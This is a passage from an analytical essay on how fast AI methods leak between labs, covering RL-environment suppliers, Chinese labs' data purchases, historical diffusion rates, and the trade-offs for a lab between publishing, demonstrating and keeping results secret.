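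Suppliers may now be a more important channel than either. Labs training models to use software need environments, such as a copy of a shopping website or a repository of faulty code, and tasks for the model to attempt there. Each task combines an instruction with a grader that scores the result, so environments and tasks together make up a large part of the method for reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counted more than 35 companies selling such environments.

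Barber and Denain collected views from 18 people at suppliers and labs and found that suppliers sell some tasks to only one customer and others to several. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and two founders independently estimated that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Some labs build their own tasks, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, which suggests that tasks can reveal something about those priorities.

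Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, a large American supplier, sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to training environments played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They published no documents to support this. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* gives a more specific account from unnamed people in the industry. An American lab pays about $10 million for a dataset that the supplier agrees not to resell for one or two months. Chinese labs then buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. On this account, Chinese labs are "months behind" because they wait for the exclusive period to end, then buy the data and train on it.

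The story is unverified and too simple. AI Proem itself notes that the published reports on Kimi and GLM models describe large efforts to generate data and build training systems, which a lab would not need if it could buy the answers. But there is substantial trade. Lawfare cites reports that the six leading Chinese labs spend over $500 million a year with American AI data companies, and says that virtually no laws govern these sales. The total is uncertain because, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got it from two data-labelling entrepreneurs who relied on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The total also covers much more than training environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

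Individual companies' sales are more informative. Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor, a large supplier, got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, and that AfterQuery, another supplier, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. The founders of two competitors criticized Mercor's Chinese business, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company was helping customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

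China is also developing its own training-data suppliers. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) puts them about six months to a year behind Silicon Valley's and reports that one, UniPat, was discussing an investment of about $300 million less than a year after its founding. An American ban on selling training data might therefore slow Chinese labs for a while, but it would also send customers to these companies.

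Environment suppliers cannot explain how quickly Chinese labs responded to o1, because the market for environments developed mostly after o1, and mathematics problems with known answers were easy to find. Suppliers more plausibly explain the short lags of 2026 on software and office tasks. If a lab keeps its training algorithm secret but buys tasks on shared contracts, it is withholding the part that DeepSeek has already published.

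### How quickly older industries leaked

Companies had trouble keeping technical secrets long before AI. In a study of 100 American firms published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. Details of what a new product or process was and how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

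OpenAI's record is roughly in line with this. The detailed account of GPT-4's design leaked four months after its release and perhaps 11 months after training ended. Rivals published a working equivalent of o1's method a little over four months after the launch, though they had rediscovered at least part of it themselves. But Mansfield measured when information reached competitors, which can be long before they have a competing product. A chemical company that knows a rival's process still has to build the plant, much as Zhipu, even knowing GPT-4's design, would still have needed the chips to train it.

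Published knowledge also takes time to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure the diffusion of ideas in the United States, and finds that science, which researchers have an incentive to publish, typically takes 3.3 years to pass between firms, compared with 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because a citation appears only after someone has used the idea and written about it. Both comparisons suggest that withholding a paper delays competitors, but not for long.

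### Publishing, showing and keeping quiet

A lab with a new capability can publish the method, show the result without the method, or tell nobody. Publishing saves every follower time, and saves weak labs the most because they would have taken longest to find the method themselves. It also helps rivals with more computing power than the publisher. For example, Epoch AI points out that American companies can read DeepSeek's papers too.

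Bostrom worries that openness would leave competitors too close together. If everybody has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. He imagines a developer that needs six months to make a finished system safe. If its lead is shorter than that, it cannot finish the work before a less careful competitor overtakes it.

A developer that demonstrates a result without publishing the method leaves followers to find a method themselves, but shows them that the search is worthwhile. The developer gets revenue and feedback from users. If it sells access to the model, followers can also buy outputs to use as data, which can replace part of the search.

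Keeping the result secret also delays followers in noticing it and deciding to match it. Each month of secrecy can delay them by up to a month, as long as nothing leaks. Aschenbrenner's historical model is the secrecy about nuclear fission results that Leo Szilard urged on American physicists in 1939 and 1940, when most of them resisted it. German scientists could have used the withheld measurements to learn which approaches could work. An AI company that wants customers cannot hide its results indefinitely.

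Secrecy harms people outside the companies. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that companies will hide their most advanced systems for longer while using them to automate research, and that only a few teams and executives will know what the systems can do. Outsiders would then be unable to find faults or prepare for the consequences. Attempts at secrecy can also fail, as they did with Q*.

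### What a safety-minded lab gains

Some labs sell frontier models but withhold their methods, hoping to earn money and stay influential without speeding up less careful competitors. The cases suggest that this works only to a limited extent, because selling a model reveals the most useful fact, that the capability exists and people will pay for it. Withholding the method delays followers only by the time they need to find it themselves. For o1, that lead over DeepSeek was at most about four months, and more likely one or two. For GPT-4, the estimated lead over Google and Anthropic was two to six months.

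A lab that wants that time for safety work would get less than the six months in Bostrom's example, even at the upper limit for DeepSeek. Delaying the launch by two months could hold followers back about as much as withholding the recipe, if the news did not leak. The lab could do both, but it would lose two months of revenue, and a competitor might launch first.

Withholding methods can be reasonable, because delaying followers by a month or two may be useful and keeping quiet costs little money. But it makes the lab's work harder for outsiders to check, which was the main complaint about GPT-4. One compromise is to publish safety research and keep capability research private, and Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures is plausibly good for both present and future generations. However, the two kinds of research are hard to separate. InstructGPT was research on making a model do what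 its users wanted, and its paper described most of what Chinese labs needed to turn a base model into a chatbot.

A lab that mainly wants to slow followers should also protect what those followers can buy. It can hide chains of thought, watch for large-scale collection of its outputs, and build its training tasks itself or pay for exclusive rights to them. Followers could otherwise use the chains of thought, outputs and tasks immediately, without understanding how the lab's training works.

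### The secrets missing from the table

The table overstates how easily followers catch up, because a parity lag is complete only once someone has matched the demonstration. Mythos Preview is the only row with no known match. Famous launches are also the most likely to attract imitators, and each lag measures only the fastest of many followers, while a typical lab took longer and some gave up.

The most effective secrets may never become known outside the company. If a company has found a better way to filter data or a cheaper way to train, outsiders may see only that its models are good or that its prices are low. They cannot measure how long followers take to match a method they don't know exists.

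A fairer test would list capabilities on the day a lab demonstrates them and track all of them, including those that nobody matches. A list made in July 2026 would have included expert-level mathematics and attacks on web browsers, where Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models. A study that chose only capabilities Chinese labs had already matched would have left out both.
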